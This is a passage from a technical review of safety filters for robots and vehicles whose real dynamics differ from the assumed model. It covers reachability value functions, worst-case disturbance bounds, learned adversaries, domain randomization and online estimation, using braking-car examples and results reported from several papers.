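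V contains the model's error over the whole manoeuvre, while the filter's prediction contains the error of a single step. At 50 decisions a second, an error of 1 m/s² in the predicted acceleration changes the predicted value of V by about 5 centimetres at a speed of 10 m/s. Errors in the filter's prediction matter more if the steps are long, or if the model is so wrong about an action's effect that the filter corrects in the wrong direction.

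The designer can train V on transitions from the system itself, so that V doesn't depend on a simplified formula for the dynamics. *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal, 2024) keeps the Hamilton-Jacobi equation but replaces the formula with a simulator. At each sampled state, the method tries many actions in the simulator, measures the resulting change of state, and takes the highest rate of increase in V as the Hamiltonian. The paper compares this with Wang and colleagues' method of learning a model and allowing for its error. For a car with slipping tyres, the verified unsafe set was 4.3% of the states tested with the simulator and 5.6% with the learned model. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 8.4% and 17.5%. The smaller unsafe sets are useful only if the simulator is accurate.

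### State critics and state-action critics

A filter that uses a state-action critic, Q(s, a), does not have to predict the next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) compared such a critic with one that scores only states, using a simulated quadruped. Both critics estimated whether the robot would avoid failures such as falls for a fixed number of steps.

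The filter with the state critic ran each proposed action through a nominal simulator for one step, scored the predicted state, and corrected the action using the gradient through the simulator. The other filter used the gradient of the state-action critic, so it needed no simulator. Both filters used a projection like the one for barrier functions and loosened it where an ensemble of critics disagreed.

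Ju and colleagues trained on flat ground with randomised physical parameters and tested on flat and uneven ground with pushes of doubled strength. Over five training runs of each design, the state-action critic led to clearly more successful runs. In one recorded run on uneven ground, the nominal simulator predicted that the safety score would drop to about 0.5, but the score of the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1, so the filter had corrected the action unnecessarily. An error in the opposite direction would leave a dangerous action uncorrected.

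Ju and colleagues also added heavy noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of half the action range. The state-action critic was slightly better when the noise was rare, but the state critic was better when it was frequent, reversing the earlier result. They attribute this to the state-action critic taking the action as a direct input. Action noise is like a bad policy in that it changes the actions but not the physics. The nominal simulator is therefore as accurate as before, while the state-action critic has to score actions unlike most of those in its data. A state-action critic avoids the simulator's errors but can make new ones on unfamiliar actions, because it learns the dynamics only from the transitions it trained on. All of these tests took place in simulation.

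### Learning the value function in the mismatched system

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the training data come from the mismatched system but the controller keeps the wrong model. A simulated arm with three joints played air hockey. It had to keep its mallet away from the sides of the table and stay within its joint limits. The controller assumed that each joint accelerates exactly as commanded:

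q̈ = a,

where q is the vector of joint angles. The simulator instead used

q̈ = a − σq̇ + ε,

with unmodelled damping −σq̇ and random noise ε of standard deviation σ. The safety value function, which here estimated the total future violation, learned from transitions in this simulator.

As σ increased, the policy became more cautious and its return fell substantially, but the safety results stayed about the same. Günster and colleagues explain that the value function already accounted for the wrong model's consequences, including the violations that model caused.

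The test is fairly mild. Damping opposes motion, so damping alone would tend to help an arm stay within its speed limits. The experiment varied damping and noise together, and neither term depends on the action, so the controller's model of how a command changes the acceleration remained correct. For the quadruped, uneven ground can change what a leg movement does. This difference may explain why a wrong model in the filter did little harm to safety in the arm study and clear harm in the quadruped study.

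A more basic problem with the approach is that the arm had to enter unsafe states for the value function to learn where they were. Günster and colleagues say this makes training on real robots difficult, and they recommend a realistic simulator with randomised physics. That again raises the question of how far the simulator differs from the robot.

### Why data alone cannot give a guarantee

A designer who has neither a trusted model nor permission to crash the machine might hope to get a guarantee from a log of past operation. Suppose that the log comes from a careful driver who never braked harder than 3 m/s². Car A has brakes that can deliver 5 m/s², car B has brakes that can deliver only 4, and they behave identically up to 3. The argument then runs as follows:

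1. Both cars could have produced this log, down to the last transition.
2. A method that uses only the log must therefore give both cars the same safe set.
3. At 10 m/s and 11 metres from the wall, car A can still stop and car B cannot.
4. If the set includes this state, the guarantee is false for car B. If it excludes the state, the guarantee survives, but only by giving up a state that is safe for car A.
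5. Many other cars fit the log too, including one whose brakes fail at every combination of distance, speed and pedal position that the log does not contain.

To be correct for all of these cars, the method has to exclude every state from which staying safe would require an unrecorded transition. This excludes almost everything except states such as a parked car, and keeping even those requires assuming that the system will repeat what it did before. A longer log shrinks the gaps between recorded states but cannot close them, because a continuous state space has infinitely many states. The gaps also tend to be largest near the edge of the safe set, under full braking or steering, which is where a filter has to act. Any useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption that links the states in the data to those outside it.

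Guaranteeing safety during learning requires prior assumptions. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) calls the task "impossible without further assumptions" and assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the model's error bars contain the true dynamics. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) points out that without prior knowledge, nobody can choose even a first experiment that is certain to be safe. It assumes that the designer already knows some safe settings, which might be ones that barely move the arm if the system is a robot arm.

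Statistical tests also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A filter's own actions can break this assumption if the calibration data contain no recoveries like those the filter performs, as Cao and Bansal note about their data.

Data from the system in operation can help only if the mismatch affects the sensor readings. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove this in *Latent Safety Filters* with a system that has one visible variable and one hidden variable that never affects it. If the hidden variable starts at zero, it stays there and the system is safe forever, but if it starts slightly above zero, it grows exponentially and the system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The sensor readings and actions are identical in both cases, and the model predicts the readings perfectly. No monitor that uses only the readings and actions can therefore tell the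 two cases apart, and no safety certificate based on the readings is valid. Mootz and colleagues also show that a guarantee with a finite margin is possible if the hidden variable has a bounded effect on safety, or if its own dynamics keep it within a limited range. Both conditions require the designer to know something about a variable that the sensors do not measure.

### What smoothness assumptions buy

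One could object that the cars in the argument are contrived. Real brakes don't fail at exactly the pedal positions missing from a log, and physical systems usually respond similarly in similar situations. This similarity is usually expressed with a Lipschitz constant L, so that the dynamics at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. If L is known, each recorded transition limits what can happen nearby. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Lipschitz continuity as the central assumption that accounts for unobserved states. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses it to compute a safe set from sampled transitions without a model of the dynamics.

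The reply is correct that smoothness is the kind of assumption the argument requires, and that it makes a guarantee possible. But the guarantee can be much weaker than what the system can actually do. Suppose the braking force changes by at most 1 m/s² for each 1 m/s² of extra command. In the log, a command of 3 delivers 3. A command of 5 could then deliver anything from 1 to 5, so the most braking the designer can count on is still the 3 delivered by the logged command. The guaranteed stopping distance from 10 m/s is 16.7 metres, although car B needs 12.5 and car A needs 10. With smoothness, the designer can extend what the driver has done to nearby speeds and distances, but can't certify harder braking than the log contains.

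Someone also has to supply the Lipschitz constant L. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) says that its guarantees depend on an overestimate of the true constant. L is often estimated from the data, but the steepest change between recorded points never exceeds the true L, and it is too low if the dynamics change more abruptly between those points. Correcting for this requires a further assumption about how abrupt the unseen changes can be. At the edge of an icy patch or when a foot touches the ground, the dynamics may change so suddenly that any valid L is too large to be useful.

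Covering the states and actions takes a lot of data, too. Halving the uncertainty between data points means halving their spacing. This takes 8 times as many points for the car, which has two state variables and one action, and 256 times as many for a system with six state variables and two actions. According to the survey, these methods also need the system to start repeatedly from chosen states. On a real machine, some of those states would have to be close to failure.

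## Guarantees when the size of the mismatch is bounded in advance

A designer who can't rule out dynamics mismatch may still be able to bound its size. For example, a mechanic may not know exactly how hard a car will brake but be confident that the brakes will slow it at 4 m/s² or more. With such a disturbance bound, the designer can compute a safe set that is valid for every real system within the bound.

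### Treating the mismatch as an opponent

Write the real dynamics as f(s, a, w), where the disturbance w can take any value in a fixed set. The worst-case approach treats w as the move of an opponent who wants a collision:

V(s) = max over control of [ min over disturbances of [ min over future times t of ℓ(sₜ) ] ].

In discrete time this function satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of [ min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) ] }.

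The opponent picks w after seeing the action, which is the more cautious order, but Tonkens and colleagues specify that it can't use knowledge of future actions. In continuous time, the Hamiltonian becomes the maximum over a of the minimum over w of ∇V·f(s, a, w), and the resulting equation is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality.

The filter now accepts an action only if V stays positive for every allowed w, and otherwise takes the action with the highest worst-case V. If V(s) > 0, at least one action keeps V positive for every allowed w, so the filter executes such an action. V therefore stays positive for every real system within the bound, and the rest of the safety proof is the same as in the ideal theorem.

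The proof allows w to change at every step and to depend on the state, the action or the past, so the same safe set covers worn brakes and gusts of wind. A step-by-step bound handles delays less well. A slow brake produces no force for the first 0.3 seconds, and a bound wide enough to allow that also allows brakes that never work, so the designer would do better to add the delay to the state.

Suppose the car's full braking delivers between 4 and 5 m/s². The weakest brakes are always the worst case, so V = d − v²/8. If the policy coasts, the switching filter starts braking 12.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and 50 metres from it at 20 m/s, which is enough even with the weakest brakes. The fixed threshold that protected the car at both speeds kept even a slow car about 10 metres from the wall. The worst-case V instead adds v²/40 to the stopping distance at 5 m/s², which is 10 metres at 20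 m/s and zero at a standstill.

If the brakes actually deliver 5 m/s², full braking raises V, and the filter switches back to the coasting policy until V has fallen again. As a result, the car brakes on about four out of five steps.

A projection filter can also account for the worst-case disturbance. If the action and the disturbance enter the dynamics linearly and separately, Tonkens and colleagues find the corner of the disturbance set that lowers h fastest and require the action to compensate for its effect. The filter still solves only a quadratic program.

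### ConDR's one-sided training

For larger systems a network has to approximate the worst-case V, and it may err in either direction. *ConDR* is a training method designed to put the errors on the cautious side. Let τ be the time remaining, V̂ the learned function and H the Hamiltonian at the gradient of V̂. The method works with the residual

r = ∂V̂/∂τ − H.

Because τ shrinks as time passes, V̂ changes at the rate H − ∂V̂/∂τ = −r under the best action and the worst disturbance. If r is positive, V̂ falls along the trajectory even under the best action, a sign that it was too high to begin with.

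If V̂ ≤ ℓ and r ≤ 0 at every state and time, V̂ is never above the true V. Such a V̂ is called a subsolution. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) gives a short proof for systems without a disturbance. If the system always takes the action that attains the Hamiltonian, V̂ never falls along the trajectory, because r ≤ 0. Since V̂ ≤ ℓ, the margin at each moment is at least V̂ at that moment, which is at least V̂ at the start. The lowest margin on the trajectory is therefore at least the starting V̂, and the true V is at least that lowest margin. The argument carries over to systems with a disturbance, because H already assumes the worst one.

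ConDR meets the first condition by construction. If N is the network's output, then

V̂(s, τ) = ℓ(s) − τ·softplus(N(s, τ)),

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is always positive. Whatever the network's weights, V̂ equals ℓ when no time remains and lies below ℓ otherwise.

The second condition depends on training. Although DeepReach's loss is symmetric, Jang and Xiao prove that, without a disturbance, a function that satisfies the equation at almost every state can be too high but never too low. The equation fails only at kinks, where the function has no gradient, and random samples practically never land on one.

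ConDR's main loss term is instead the average of max(0, r + ε) for a chosen margin ε > 0. It is zero wherever r ≤ −ε, so training can miss its target by up to ε and still leave r ≤ 0. On its own, this term has a useless solution. In an ablation, the network learned to classify every state as unsafe. ConDR therefore adds the average of

min{ |r + ε|, ℓ − V̂ },

which is small only where one of the two conditions is nearly an equality, as one always is in the exact solution. A third term, with a smaller weight, penalizes residuals far below −ε.

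Let U be the exact solution that this training aims for. It is the worst-case value when a margin t seconds ahead counts as εt lower:

U(s, τ) = max over control of [ min over disturbances and times t ≤ τ of ( ℓ(sₜ) − εt ) ].

The amount subtracted is between 0 and ετ, so V − ετ ≤ U ≤ V. The paper proves the same bounds from the differential equation. U satisfies both conditions, so it can't exceed V. Subtracting ετ from V lowers the residual by ε without changing the gradient with respect to the state, so V − ετ meets the stricter condition r ≤ −ε. U is the largest function that meets this condition, so it can't be lower than V − ετ.

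In most of the tests, ε was 0.02 and the horizon was one second, so the exact solution loses at most 0.02 of margin. The aircraft had a collision radius of 0.25.

### One margin for two kinds of error

If a trained network does not meet the target, raising the filter's threshold can compensate. If r ≤ δ everywhere for some δ ≥ 0, then V̂ − δτ satisfies both conditions, so V̂ ≤ V + δτ. Raising the threshold from 0 to δT therefore restores the guarantee over a horizon T. With δ = 0.1 metres per second and a horizon of two seconds, the threshold is 0.2 metres. The certificate of Solanki and colleagues has the same form, but it must also include negative residuals and the error at the final time.

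Mismatch enters through the Hamiltonian. Let Ĥ be the Hamiltonian of the assumed dynamics and H that of the real ones, both at the gradient of V̂. If r ≤ −ε under the assumed dynamics and Ĥ and H differ by at most ε everywhere, then

∂V̂/∂τ − H = (∂V̂/∂τ − Ĥ) + (Ĥ − H) ≤ −ε + ε = 0.

V̂ is then a subsolution for the real system, so every state it labels safe is safe. The proof uses only Ĥ − H, so mismatch that makes the real system easier to control does not weaken the guarantee.

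When the two results are combined, ε has to cover both the learning error and the mismatch. Suppose training misses its target by up to e, so that r ≤ −ε + e, and the mismatch lowers the Hamiltonian by up to m. The residual for the real system is then at most e + m − ε, and the guarantee holds without a higher threshold only if e + m ≤ ε. With ε = 0.02, a learning error of 0.015 leaves 0.005 for the mismatch. If e + m is larger than ε, the filter needs a threshold of (e + m − ε)T.

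A uniform ε is also a blunt way to describe mismatch. Brakes of 4 m/s² instead of 5 lower the car's Hamiltonian by v/5, so to cover speeds up to 20 m/s, ε must be 4 everywhere. The car may need five seconds to stop, and over that horizon the exact solution U requires these distances:

| Speed (m/s) | Brakes of 5 m/s², no margin | Worst-case brakes, 4 m/s² | Brakes of 5 m/s², ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
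| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 20 m |
| 10 | 10 m | 12.5 m | 30 m |
| 20 | 40 m | 50 m | 60 m |

With the uniform margin, a car parked 15 metres from the wall counts as unsafe, but ε covers any cause that lowers the Hamiltonian by at most 4, including causes the designer never thought of. ConDR's Hamiltonian includes a disturbance, so a designer can model the brakes' known weakness as part of that disturbance and keep a smaller ε for everything else.

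### Does the trained network meet the condition?

The mismatch theorem requires r ≤ −ε at every state and time. The ConDR paper tested a weaker condition, r ≤ 0, at 200,000 random points for each system. The condition failed at 1% of points for a three-variable problem with two aircraft, and at 3% for each of the systems with six, nine and thirteen variables. DeepReach and MADR violated their conditions at 25% to 52% of points.

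Some of the misses were large. In the six-variable problem, about one point in a hundred had a residual above 0.033, against a target of −0.02. At those points, learning error alone was more than twice the margin, which left no room for mismatch. For the thirteen-variable quadrotor, where ε was 0.085, about one point in a hundred had a residual above 0.158.

The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about these trained networks, even with no mismatch. Its conclusion also does not hold at every state, because V̂ was above the true V at about 4% of states in the three-variable problem and 0.6% in the six-variable one. The paper states that its theorem about U concerns the exact solution, and that finitely many samples can give only a probabilistic estimate of δ.

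The networks were still much more conservative than the baselines. ConDR missed 0.09% of the unsafe states in the three-variable problem and 0.06% in the six-variable one, while DeepReach missed 0.22% and 1.23%. A result by Jang and Xiao helps explain why so few violations turned into dangerous labels. For V̂ to be too high by b, the positive residuals along the trajectory must add up to at least b over time. A tenth of a second in a patch where r = 0.05 adds only 0.005.

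Raising DeepReach's threshold achieves part of the improvement without new training. When the threshold is high enough that DeepReach misses less than 1% of the unsafe states, its unsafe set covers 9.0% of the three-variable state space, compared with 8.8% for ConDR at the same standard. In six variables, the two figures are practically equal. The stronger evidence for ConDR is its collision rates, which were lower than DeepReach's in every setting and stayed roughly level until the mismatch reached about ε.

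Proving the condition would close the gap. The solver that Solanki and colleagues used on a small network can do this in principle, but they note that no exact procedure can work for all problems of this kind. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) verified value functions on all nine tasks in its benchmark. It leaves the error of neural-network dynamics models for future work, so those proofs hold only for the model. Jang and Xiao, who also train towards a margin of 0.02, say they do not claim formal soundness.

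### Learning the opponent

Reinforcement learning can approximate the worst case without a formula for the dynamics. The usual design trains three networks together: a critic Q(s, a, w), a controller that raises Q, and a disturbance policy that lowers it. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) keeps the disturbance policy after training so that its filter can estimate the most harmful response to each action at run time. The approach scales well enough that Wu and colleagues used it to build filters for a contest between two robots with 62 observed variables and 12 action variables.

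Two networks that train against each other may never converge. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its training method converges, but only locally. At a local solution, small changes to the disturbance policy don't make it more harmful, but a completely different disturbance might be far worse. *Synthesis and Deployment* accordingly calls the learned disturbance a "best-effort worst-case" response.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines a controller's value against a given adversary, which is never lower than its value against the worst possible adversary, also defined in the paper. The paper proves that its iteration finds the largest robust safe set when there are finitely many states and actions and each step is computed exactly. A practical algorithm has only a learned adversary, so if that adversary is weak, the critic's values are higher than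 the true worst-case values.

Suppose the bound allows braking as weak as 4 m/s², but the learned opponent never weakens it below 4.5 m/s². The critic then learns V = d − v²/9, so at 10 m/s the filter starts braking only when the car is 11.1 metres from the wall. A car with the weakest allowed brakes hits the wall at 3.3 m/s, even though its mismatch is within the bound.

A test against the same opponent would not reveal the problem. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) reports no violations against learned worst-case disturbances, but this does not rule out violations under other disturbances within the bound. ISAACS, which missed nearly all of the unsafe set in the MADR paper's pursuit game, also trains against a learned opponent. MAGICS and *Synthesis and Deployment* also use a discounted Bellman equation, which raises the values further.

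An undertrained controller has the opposite effect, because it makes V too low and the filter too cautious. The two errors can partly cancel, but a designer can't count on that.

### An opponent inside a world model

With a world model, it isn't even clear what the bound should limit. The internal state may consist of a thousand numbers with no physical meaning, and most changes to them correspond to nothing that could happen. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, take the bound from the model's own uncertainty. Their method, LUCID, works as follows:

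1. The world model predicts a probability distribution over the next internal state.
2. The opponent may replace it with another distribution, as long as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much distributions differ, stays below a limit. The new distribution must also rarely produce states that a detector rejects as unlike the training data.
3. Held-out runs set both limits. The method records the largest score in each run and picks a limit that covers a chosen share of whole runs, such as 99%.
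4. A critic, a controller and a disturbance network then train against one another inside the world model.

Seo and Bajcsy tested this on a simulated car that moved at 1 m/s past a round obstacle, while a disturbance added up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. The world model saw only images, but the true worst-case V was computable on a grid. A filter trained on the model's average predictions classified 34% of the unsafe states as safe. LUCID's result depended heavily on the size of the bound:

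| Limit on the opponent | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated divergence | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated divergence | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated divergence | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Calibrated divergence, no detector | 0.0% | 75.9% |

The tradeoff between safety and task completion was similar in a simulated task where a robot arm tilts one block to slide another onto a third. The researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 settings of mass, friction and bounce. With LUCID, 77 demonstrations stayed free of failure in all 20 settings, compared with 11 for a filter trained on average predictions. A version without the detector kept 90 free of failure but completed the task in 5% of runs, while LUCID completed it in 34%.

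LUCID gives no worst-case guarantee. Even with the calibrated limits, it labelled 6.6% of the unsafe states safe. Seo and Bajcsy explain that training enforces the limits only through penalties and may not find the worst disturbance, and that the calibration holds on average over runs like the held-out runs. The opponent moves away from such runs by design, which may weaken the coverage further. The opponent also can't produce an outcome the world model never learned to represent, such as ice if every training run was on dry ground.

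### Bounding the average cost

A designer may settle for a limit on the average amount of violation. In domain randomization, a common way to prepare for mismatch, the policy trains in many simulators with randomly varied physics. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, start from a bound on what can happen when such a policy moves to the real system:

C_real ≤ C_sim + γL/(1 − γ) · D.

C_real is the expected discounted cost on the real system, and C_sim is the same cost averaged over the simulators. L limits how fast the expected future cost can change between nearby states. D is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

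The bound comes from replacing the simulated dynamics with the real ones one step at a time. Each replacement shifts the next state by D on average, which changes the future cost by at most L·D. Discounting these changes and adding them up gives the factor γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and L = 1 per metre, an error of one centimetre per step adds 0.99 to the bound, about as much as one step of violation with a cost of 1.

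Plain domain randomization limits C_sim but does not account for the second term. Suppose the simulated cars have brakes spread evenly between 4 and 6 m/s², and the limit allows collisions in a quarter of runs. A policy that starts braking 11.1 metres from the wall, at a speed of 10 m/s, meets the limit because only cars with brakes below 4.5 m/s² crash. But if the one real car has brakes that deliver 4.2 m/s², it crashes every time.

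Simulators can also all err in the same direction, which is a separate problem from averaging. As and colleagues construct an example in which one state brings both reward and cost. In every simulator, action 1 leads to that state with probability ½ + ε and action 2 with probability ½. In the real system, both probabilities are higher by ε. If the cost limit corresponds to a probability of ½ + ε, training picks action 1 for its reward, and the real system exceeds the limit. Reweighting the simulators does not help, however small ε is. In a separate test on a simulated race car, widening the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make the policy safe.

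SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost during training in place of the missing term. Nobody can compute D without the real dynamics, so the penalty is λ times the variance of the next states that an ensemble of simulators predicts. The supporting theorem assumes that the real dynamics lie within a set distance of the mixture of simulators, and its result still depends on that distance. Disagreement among the simulators can't reveal an error they all share.

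SPiDR met its cost limits on a real race car and a four-legged robot, while domain randomization met them in simulation but exceeded them on the real robots. To choose λ, As and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and lowering it on the real robot until the cost approaches the limit. The first run is therefore safe only if the initial λ is large enough, and they say prior knowledge can ensure this.

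### Who checks the bound, and what it costs

Each of these guarantees holds only if the mismatch stays within the assumed limit, and none of the proofs can establish that it will. A log of past operation can't establish this either, for the same reason that it can't establish a safe set.

A bound on the mismatch is still an assumption, but a more convenient one than an exact model. Assuming that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² is safer than assuming exactly 5, and a mechanic can test it. A small error in the bound also tends to have small consequences. If the brakes deliver 3.9 m/s², a car that starts braking 12.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s hits it at 1.6 m/s. If they deliver only 3 m/s², it hits at 5 m/s, compared with 6.3 m/s under a filter that assumed 5 m/s² and so braked later. Bounds become harder to test as more of the method is learned, because no similar physical test can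 measure a Hamiltonian error at the gradient of a neural network, or a divergence between distributions over internal states.

A generous bound is the obvious precaution, but the guarantee can quickly become more conservative as the bound grows. Suppose the car's brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², and an unknown force can accelerate it towards the wall at up to some limit. At 10 m/s, the guaranteed stopping distance is 12.5 metres for a limit of 1 m/s², 25 metres for 3 and 50 metres for 4. At a limit of 5, a moving car is not guaranteed to stop. Above 5, the force could push even a parked car into the wall, so the safe set over an unlimited horizon is empty.

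An empty safe set is mathematically valid. Tonkens and colleagues note that it counts as control invariant, while Li, Hu and colleagues assume that the robust safe set contains at least one state. In practice, an empty set makes the filter override every action without any guarantee of safety, which can be worse than having no filter. With the ConDR network that labelled every state unsafe, collisions occurred in 35% of runs, about twice the rate without a filter.

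A smaller bound keeps more of the safe set, but justifying it requires better information about the mismatch. A designer can get some of that information in advance by bounding each cause separately, as with the brakes, instead of using one bound for all of them. The rest has to come from measurements while the system is running.

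## Guarantees that rely on measuring the mismatch during operation

A system that measures its own prediction errors can start with a wide disturbance bound, narrow it as measurements accumulate, and widen it if the predictions get worse. *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018) compares this to learning to drive. A new driver goes slowly and brakes often, then relaxes as she gets better at predicting other drivers and judging her own abilities.

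### Estimating the disturbance from flight data

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, treat the real dynamics as a known model plus an unknown disturbance w(s) that varies with the state. To keep the theory simple, they assume that w does not depend on the action. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Record the state, the action and the measured rate of change while the system runs.
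2. Subtract the rate that the model predicts from the measured one. The difference gives a sample of w at that state.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, to the samples. It gives an estimate of w at every state and a standard deviation, which is small near the samples and larger far from them.
4. Set the disturbance bound at each state to an interval around the estimate, wide enough for a chosen confidence level such as 95%.
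5. Recompute the worst-case V with the new bound.

The bound does not have to be right everywhere. Fisac and colleagues prove that, for any level c ≥ 0, if the real disturbance is within the bound at every state where V = c, the safest policy keeps the system in the region where V ≥ c. To leave that region, the system would have to cross the surface V = c, where the safest action keeps V from decreasing, whatever the disturbance within the bound.

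For example, suppose the model is wrong only in the last four metres before the wall, where the road slopes downhill. Every state with V = 5 is at least 5 metres from the wall, so the slope does not affect a filter that keeps V at 5 or above.

The theorem does not identify a level at which the bound holds. The filter therefore keeps checking new measurements against the model and takes over when confidence in the bound falls to a set minimum. It then uses the safest action instead of the smallest sufficient correction. The safest action gives the largest predicted increase in V, so it moves the system towards levels where the model may still be right.

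The resulting guarantee is partly worst-case and partly probabilistic. If the bound holds on a level surface, the system stays inside that surface for any disturbance within the bound. The probability that the bound holds comes from the Gaussian process. Intervals with 95% confidence at each state generally give less than 95% confidence over a whole surface. If the errors at 20 states were independent, all 20 intervals would hold only 36% of the time. Correlation between errors at nearby states raises this probability, but that correlation rests on an assumption about how smoothly w varies.

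Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small quadrotor that used reinforcement learning to follow a vertical trajectory close to the ground. The safety analysis treated the vehicle as a point mass. The quadrotor started with uninformative policies and learned a suitable one without crashing. The researchers then turned on a fan, creating a disturbance the vehicle had never encountered. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground, even though its safety policy was designed for a worst-case disturbance. With the check, the filter detected that the measurements contradicted the model and moved the vehicle away from the uncertain region. The experiment shows that the check can prevent a crash, but it does not provide a collision rate.

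The paper also derives how long the system can rely on the bound after a measurement. If the measured disturbance is a distance m inside the edge of the bound, the bound stays valid for at least

Δt = m / ((L_w + L_D) C),

where L_w and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and the bound change from state to state, and C limits how fast the state changes. Suppose that the disturbance depends only on position, changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre, and is 0.5 m/s² inside a uniform bound. At 10 m/s, the bound is then valid for at least another half second. At the edge of a fan's airflow, the disturbance might change by 3 m/s² within 10 centimetres. The guaranteed time is then less than 2 milliseconds, a small fraction of one control step at 50 decisions a second.

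### Estimating parameters and simulating ahead

A disturbance that is independent of the action cannot represent weak brakes or an unknown load on a robot arm. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) instead estimates physical parameters such as mass. It first uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train a safety policy that takes the state and the parameters as inputs.

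During operation, the method keeps a best estimate of the parameters and a set P of plausible values, for example everything within two standard deviations of the estimate. At each step, it simulates the safety policy from the current state once for each value in P and takes the lowest margin across all the simulations. If this margin is above a threshold, the robot may take any action. Otherwise it follows the safety policy. After each step, the method uses the outcome to update the estimate and P.

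If P is a finite set containing the true parameters, the lowest simulated margin is guaranteed not to exceed the true safety value over the simulated horizon. This holds because the safety policy can't do better than the best possible policy, and the minimum over P can't exceed the value at the true parameters. For a continuous range of parameters, the method simulates only a sample of values and, according to Shih and colleagues, loses the guarantee. The filter checks the current state instead of the proposed action, so the threshold has to cover the most margin that a bad action can lose in one step.

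Simulating from one state is much faster than recomputing V over a grid. The simulation took 0.056 seconds for a car with three state variables, while Shih and colleagues give a time of about 2 seconds for the Gaussian-process method on a system with two.

They compared the method with a filter that kept the wrong parameters, in 200 simulated trials per setting. In the hardest trials, the robots started in difficult positions, and the true mass was up to 30% below the initial estimate. The following percentages of trials had no collision:

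| Simulated system | Fixed, wrong mass | Updated mass |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with two joints | 85% | 99.5% |
| Arm with three joints | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Arm with three joints and damping | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 85% | 95% |

There was little difference when the robots started from random positions, because they rarely came close to danger. The three-joint arm without damping still hit the obstacle in about 60% of the hard trials after updating. Shih and colleagues say that damping makes a good safety policy easier to learn, so much of the remaining failure probably came from a poorly learned fallback policy, which measuring the mass cannot correct. The tests also added noise to the control inputs, which the theorem does not cover.

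Updating also made the filter less conservative. In a test with the three-variable car, a filter that kept its wide initial estimate avoided the obstacle so early that the car missed its goal. With updating, the car reached the goal.

### Repairing the value function locally

V can also change because the environment does, for example when a new obstacle appears. Solving for V from scratch may take too long, but the old V is often nearly right. Tonkens and colleagues therefore start from an existing function h, which may be learned, hand-designed or even unsafe, and repair it while the robot moves. Their first method, RefineCBF, repeats the update

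h ← min{ ℓ, h + Δ·H },

where H is the Hamiltonian at the gradient of h, including the worst disturbance, and Δ is a time step. This is the usual grid computation with a different starting function, so it may not converge to the true V. But if h starts at or below the margin ℓ, it can never end up above V, and the set it labels safe is control invariant. A bad start can therefore make the final filter too cautious, but not unsafe.

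The theorem covers the function only after it has converged. Before that, the update can raise h at some states and label unsafe ones as safe. A variant called SafeAdapt-RefineCBF prevents this by first repeating

h ← h + Δ·min{ 0, H }.

This update can only lower h, so the set labelled safe shrinks, never gaining a state, until it is control invariant. The method then switches to the ordinary update, which can expand the set again. Tonkens and colleagues prove that the set remains control invariant as it expands.

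HJ-Patch, the faster method, uses only the shrinking update and applies it only near the boundary of the safe set. It keeps a list of grid points where h might still have to fall. When h falls at a point, the method adds the neighbouring points to the list, and it stops when the list is empty. This leaves the largest control invariant part of the original set. HJ-Patch suits a learned function that is mostly right but has some dangerous errors. It can't make an overly cautious function less cautious, because the set can't grow.

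SafeAdapt-RefineCBF and HJ-Patch label fewer unsafe states as safe with every iteration, but this does not make the robot safer at every step. Tonkens and colleagues point out that after a sudden change for the worse, the robot may already be in a state that the old function wrongly labels safe. The methods could then correct the label and still be unable to prevent a crash.

In a simulation where a wheeled robot discovered obstacles with a short-range sensor, computing speed determined whether the robot avoided them. Solving from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. RefineCBF was fast enough on a graphics processor but failed on an ordinary processor. HJ-Patch avoided collisions on an ordinary processor in 9 of 10 runs. According to the logs, two successive updates reached the filter late in the tenth run, which may explain the failure.

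Tonkens and colleagues also ran RefineCBF on real robots, against a version that did not receive new information about the environment:

- A quadcopter flew around a large obstacle that hid a second one. The adaptive filter avoided the hidden obstacle in 10 of 10 trials, and the non-adaptive one led to a collision every time.
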